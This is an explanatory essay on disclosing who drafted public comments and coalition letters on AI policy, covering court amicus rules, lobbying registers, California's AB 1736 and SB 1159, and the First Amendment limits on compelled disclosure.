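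A hidden drafter's wording can end up in the law. Spangher and colleagues used software to match comments to provisions that changed between the proposed and final rules. Agencies had directly adopted wording from 10.8% of the comments matched to a rewritten provision and 26% of those matched to a new one. A language model made these judgements, and people who checked 70 of them confirmed 80%, so the percentages are approximate. They still suggest that agencies should record which submission a borrowed passage came from.

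This would be easier to trace if regulators cited individual comments in their final decisions. Spangher and colleagues note that the FCC, unusually, cited comments by identification number when it repealed its net neutrality rules.

### Authorship and funding rules for court briefs

US courts already require outsiders who file amicus briefs to disclose some information about who drafted them. Coalitions often file these briefs, and judges have the same reason as officials to wonder whether a supposedly independent submission came from one of the parties.

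The current wording of Rule 37.6, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rules of the Court* (2026), requires each amicus brief to disclose:

- whether counsel for a party wrote any of the brief;
- whether a party or its counsel gave money intended to fund the brief's preparation or submission;
- the name of anyone else who gave such money, apart from the amicus, its members and its counsel.

The disclosure goes in the first footnote on the first page of text. Briefs filed by the official lawyers of federal, state, local and tribal governments are exempt.

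Since January 2023, an amicus has needed neither the parties' consent nor the court's permission to file such a brief, according to a notice announcing the *Revised Version of the Rules of the Court* (2022). This arguably makes the footnote more important, since nobody screens the briefs beforehand.

Rule 29 of the *Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure*, which covers the federal appeals courts, has similar requirements. In September 2009, the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's governing body, approved the amendment that added them, according to the Gallagher Law Library's *Approved Federal Court Rules Changes* (2009).

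The 2023 letter to Congress on AI and copyright shows how disclosure rules differ between courts and legislatures. Sy Damle helped to draft the letter while defending OpenAI in a copyright suit. No rule required the coalition to disclose this to Congress, but if it had filed the same text as an amicus brief in an appeal of that suit, it would have had to disclose that a party's counsel had written part of it.

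Agencies couldn't simply copy Rule 37.6, though, because its authorship disclosure covers only the parties to a case. If a company that isn't a party ghost-writes an amicus brief, the brief has to name it only if it also helped fund the brief, and not even then if it belongs to the association filing it. A consultation has no parties, so the sample question covers any outside drafter.

### The failed attempt to name new members

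Because of the exemption for members, a company could join an association shortly before the association files a brief, pay for the brief and remain unnamed. An advisory committee of judges and lawyers spent several years trying to close this gap in Rule 29.

Proposed amendments to the federal appellate rules would have required an amicus to name anyone who gave more than $100 for the brief and had been a member for less than a year. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) describes how this requirement was dropped. The Judicial Conference sent the amendments to the Supreme Court in September 2025, but the rule-making committees withdrew them in March 2026 after the Conference's executive committee raised concerns. In April, after discussing the strength of the opposition and the "unclear extent of the problem", the advisory committee voted 5–1, with one abstention,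 to drop the requirement.

The revised version still goes beyond the current rule. An amicus would have to disclose whether a party or its counsel owned or controlled most of the organisation filing the brief. If a party knew that an amicus had left out a required disclosure about the party's involvement, the party would have to make it. An organisation less than a year old would also have to give the date of its creation, which is a simple way to alert a judge to a coalition set up for one case.

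The judiciary's main rules committee approved this version unanimously on 3 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026). It still needed approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, followed by review by Congress. Under the usual timetable, it can't take effect before December 2027.

Such rules are easy to misdescribe. The National Taxpayers Union's *US Courts Withdraw Disastrous Donor Privacy Rule Change for Amicus Filers* objects that the original proposal would have exposed people who gave as little as $100 to an organisation, but it also acknowledges that the proposal applied only to money donors had earmarked for amicus work. A rule limited to earmarked money is easier to defend, though naming even those donors could deter some people from giving.

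### Lobbying registers

Lobbying law in the United States mostly doesn't cover the drafting of consultation responses. Under the *Lobbying Disclosure Act* of 1995, lobbying contacts don't include written comments filed in a public proceeding, or replies to a Federal Register notice that go to the official named in the notice. A law firm can therefore draft comments for 20 companies without having to report that work as lobbying, unless it also prepared the material for use in meetings or other contacts that do count.

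A coalition letter to members of Congress is different, because writing to them for a paying client is an ordinary lobbying contact. But the quarterly lobbying reports, which give the client, the issues and the amount of money, don't list the letters a lobbyist wrote.

When a coalition hires lobbyists, the act requires their filings to identify any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to the lobbying and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling it. The rule can reveal a funder, but it applies only to registered lobbying.

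The European Union's Transparency Register covers more of the relevant work. The 2021 agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission explicitly includes taking part in consultations and preparing or commissioning open letters. Lobbyists must register before certain activities, such as meeting senior decision-makers. Registrants must disclose information on their budgets, and consultancies must list their clients. The code of conduct also requires registrants to declare whom they represent when dealing with the institutions. None of these rules requires an open letter to name its drafter, so a reader can learn that a consultancy works for an AI company but not that it wrote a particular letter.

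The UK's rules are much narrower. The *Transparency of Lobbying, Non-Party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014* requires consultant lobbyists to register if clients pay them to communicate personally with ministers or permanent secretaries (the most senior civil servants). They must list those clients every quarter. A company's own lobbyists don't have to register, and neither does a consultant who only writes responses for someone else to send to a department's consultation team.

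| Rule | Does it name the drafter? | Does it name the funder? |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court Rule 37.6 and Appellate Rule 29 | Only if counsel for a party wrote some of the brief | Yes, except the amicus's members and its own counsel |
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | No | Clients and some coalition backers, but not for comments in a public docket |
| EU Transparency Register | No | Clients and budgets, but not for each document |
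| UK consultant lobbying register | No | Clients of consultants who contact ministers or permanent secretaries |

The court rules are the closest model for a consultation because they attach the disclosure to the document. A register can help an investigator draw up a list of candidates, but an official reading one letter would have to search the register and guess which client was relevant.

### California's AB 1736

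California's *Political Reform Act* has long banned lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support. AB 1736, which the governor signed on 13 July 2026, extends the ban to organisations that employ a lobbyist or hire a lobbying firm, effective 1 January 2027. The bill passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 36–0, according to Nakano (2026) in *Legislative Update*.

The enacted text of AB 1736 prohibits two things:

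- creating, or attempting to create, a "fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" of a proposed legislative or administrative action;
- causing a communication to go to state officials in the name of a fictitious person, or of a real person who has not consented.

The statute refers to a "lobbying employer", although the act's defined term is "lobbyist employer". The bill's title and official summary use the defined term, so a court would presumably treat the two terms as the same.

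It is less clear whether the ban covers a company that drafts a letter for real organisations to sign. The consent rule doesn't cover this if the organisations agreed, but the false-appearance rule might, because the text doesn't define "fictitious appearance".

The false-appearance rule should arguably be read broadly, because it would add nothing to the consent rule if it covered only invented people and missing consent. The Fair Political Practices Commission, which sponsored the bill, also describes the banned practice as "astroturfing", meaning a campaign that imitates a grassroots movement. Many people would use that word for a company that pays ten obscure groups to sign its letter.

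The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail. If ten real organisations oppose a proposal, their disapproval isn't fictitious, even if someone else wrote their letter. The bill's author described it as a measure against "AI generated fictitious people". A violation can also be a misdemeanour, and courts usually hesitate to read an unclear criminal law broadly. The Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736 (Pellerin)* (2026) found only one enforcement action under the existing rules, a $2,000 fine in 2012 against a lobbying firm and a lobbyist over a message sent to the legislature on behalf of a coalition that didn't exist.

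The comment on AI rules that the California Chamber of Commerce drafted for 18 legislators would therefore probably be lawful under the new version, because the legislators really signed it and nobody has shown that they disagreed with it. A coalition with a name and a website but no members would be a much better target for regulators. A group that exists but signs whatever its only funder sends falls between these two cases, and no court ruling or official guidance seems to settle whether that is lawful.

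The Assembly Committee on Elections explains that the act covers lobbying on state legislation and state agencies' regulations, but not lobbying of federal, city, county or other local bodies. The ban therefore probably wouldn't apply to campaigns aimed at regional air districts. It also doesn't apply to a company that employs no California lobbyist and hires no lobbying firm.

Proving what an employer knew may also be difficult. In the net neutrality case, investigators found no direct evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, although the campaign's organisers had largely ignored clear warning signs. AB 1736's wording doesn't require knowledge, but the employer must have created the false appearance or caused the message, and a company could argue that its contractor did both.

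Detection can help the Commission decide where to look. A batch of letters with identical text and signatories that have no other public presence would justify an inquiry. The Commission can then subpoena the contracts and consent records.

### SB 1159 and AI systems as commenters

SB 1159 deals with a different problem, software that takes part in government proceedings as if it were a member of the public. The Assembly passed it 74–0 and the Senate agreed to the final version 37–0 (LegiScan, *CA SB1159*, 2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. It has no urgency clause, so it should also take effect on 1 January 2027.

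As enacted, *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026) excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from the meaning of "persons" and "members of the public" in seven California laws on public records, open meetings, state rulemaking, environmental review and coastal planning. A separate section bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a human being appeared before a government agency or submitted information to it, but sets no penalty of its own.

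Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says the change makes clear that comments at local government meetings must come from real people. The law also covers state rulemaking, and companies and associations can still comment.

The law also protects people who use AI to help with their own comments, as long as the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by one person. Asking a chatbot to improve a letter is clearly protected, but setting up software to object to every housing project in the state may not be.

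The bill may have little practical effect. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) observed that no government agency treated AI systems as people, so it wasn't entirely clear what the bill would change. The ban on faking a human participant, which the bill's author agreed to add at that stage, is probably more important.

SB 1159 lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" to determine whether AI is present. But according to the committee, the tools that state law requires AI companies to provide detect AI-generated audio, images and video. Such a tool might expose a fake speaker on a video call, but it wouldn't work on a written comment.

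The law hardly applies to hidden authorship, because real companies that agree to sign a trade association's letter do take part, whether or not the association used AI to write it. An early version of the law also covered the *Political Reform Act*, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), but the final list of seven laws omits it.

### Federal proposals

Federal reform has produced advice but no new law. In a 2021 report to ACUS, Steven Balla, Reeve Bull and colleagues distinguished between mass, computer-generated and fraudulent comments. That June, ACUS adopted a recommendation on the subject, which advises agencies to let people report comments that someone else filed in their names, and to remove or anonymise such comments on request. Under the recommendation, an agency that relies on a comment it knows was filed under a false name should put an anonymised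 version in the docket.

This is a sensible approach because the agency keeps the information without attaching it to the person whose name was misused. The recommendation is advisory, so each agency decides whether to follow it.

The *Comment Integrity and Management Act*, which passed the House of Representatives in 2024, would have gone further by requiring agencies to check that a human was submitting each electronic comment and to have policies for handling mass and computer-generated comments. The Senate didn't pass it, so it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

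Even if the bill had become law, it would have done little about hidden drafters. An office manager who uploads a letter that a lobbyist wrote would pass the check for a human submitter. The bill was better suited to stopping automated floods of comments.

### Anonymous speech and association

The most serious legal objection to disclosure in the United States comes from the First Amendment, which protects some anonymous speech and private association. Three Supreme Court cases matter most:

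- In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the court refused to let Alabama obtain the civil rights group's membership lists. Members whose names had come out before had lost jobs and faced violence.
- In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it ruled for Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax.
- In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors. The state had an interest in preventing fraud, but collecting the names from every charity was not narrowly tailored to it.

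*McIntyre* is the hardest precedent to reconcile with a compulsory question about who drafted a comment, because it protected an author's choice to leave her name off a document. But she was expressing her own views to voters, and the court distinguished her case from an earlier one in which it had approved limited disclosure by lobbyists, who deal directly with officials. In 2009 a federal appeals court also upheld the rule that makes lobbying coalitions name their major active backers, which the National Association of Manufacturers had challenged.

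So a narrow compulsory rule might survive, particularly if it covered only organisations and only money spent on the document itself. Such a rule would be much easier to defend than one demanding a full list of donors or members. But *Bonta* came after the 2009 ruling, and a government would need evidence that the problem was serious enough to justify the rule. The judges revising Rule 29 had trouble on this point. Nobody knows how many AI policy letters have a hidden drafter, so a compulsory rule is hard to justify at present.

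An optional question largely avoids these cases, as long as the agency doesn't penalize a blank answer, for example by giving the submission less weight.

Detection can threaten anonymity even without a disclosure rule. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, the two groups that opposed SB 1159, warned that officials might have to investigate commenters to decide who was genuine. Oakland Privacy pointed out that people may speak under an alias at local meetings in California. An agency should therefore not run writing-style tests to identify an individual who chose to comment anonymously. It has a much better case for asking about a letter in which 20 named organisations claim to speak for an industry.

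### Small groups that need help

A six-person company may be able to take part only because its trade association drafts the letter. If disclosure leads opponents to dismiss the letter as industry propaganda, the company may stop signing, and the agency will hear mostly from firms that can afford their own lawyers.

Good design reduces this burden. The question of who drafted a submission takes a minute to answer, and "our trade association drafted this and we agree with it" is a respectable answer. The agency can state on the form that getting help is normal. It can also invite small organisations to answer two or three specific questions in their own words, which would be easier for them and more informative for the agency than a ten-page legal letter.

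Some of the downside will remain, because an agency can't control how opponents or journalists use the answers. The agency could publish only the type of drafter, such as "trade association" or "law firm", and keep the drafter's name on file. That would be less useful to the public, but officials would still know which letters had a common source. Records law may prevent the agency from promising to keep the name private.

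### Unequal treatment and false accusations

An agency has its own reasons to scrutinise some letters more than others. If it favours a licensing rule, it may check opponents' letters for hidden industry drafters but never check whether one advocacy group wrote most of the letters in support. *NAACP v. Alabama* shows how harmful selective scrutiny can be, since Alabama demanded the NAACP's membership lists while trying to expel the group from the state.

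The best protection is for the agency to choose its detection method before the submissions arrive, apply it to the whole docket and publish the results for both sides. The staff who check the matches can work from copies of the submissions with names and conclusions removed. An outside body could repeat the comparison later if the agency has kept the files.

False accusations are a risk even when everyone acts in good faith, because most flagged letters may have no hidden industry drafter if such drafters are rare. An agency should therefore never publish a list of flagged letters as "industry-written", and it should correct the docket if it was wrong about a letter.

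Officials can also exaggerate once a story spreads. A group of associations representing California's local governments told the legislature that "many" of the people the South Coast air district had contacted said they were unaware of the messages in their names. The district's records showed three such people, which was a good reason to investigate without exaggerating the number.

### Evasion

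People with the most to hide won't answer an optional question honestly. Some invented numbers illustrate what the question could still achieve.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 coalition letters have a hidden drafter, and that the submission form includes a question about who wrote the letter. For those 100 letters, 40 submitters name the drafter, 50 leave the question blank and ten falsely state that the signatories wrote the letter. For the other 900, 700 submitters truthfully state that the signatories wrote it and 200 leave the question blank.

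The agency learns of 40 drafters without running any software. Of the 250 letters with a blank answer, 20% have a hidden drafter, compared with 10% of all the letters. A blank is only slightly suspicious, and treating it as an admission would be wrong four times out of five. Of the 710 letters whose signatories claim to have written them, about 1.4% have a hidden drafter.

The result depends on how many people are willing to lie. If all 60 people who don't disclose lied instead of leaving the answer blank, the share of self-authorship claims that are false would rise to about 8%. Agencies could test this by running text comparisons on a random sample of answers, including some that look ordinary.

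The question may also change behaviour before anyone files. An organiser who has to state that every signatory approved the final text has a reason to send it to them. A signatory who sees a question about funding on the form may ask who is paying. Two organisations resigned from the child-safety coalition once they learned that OpenAI was funding it. A routine question could have prompted them to find out before they joined.
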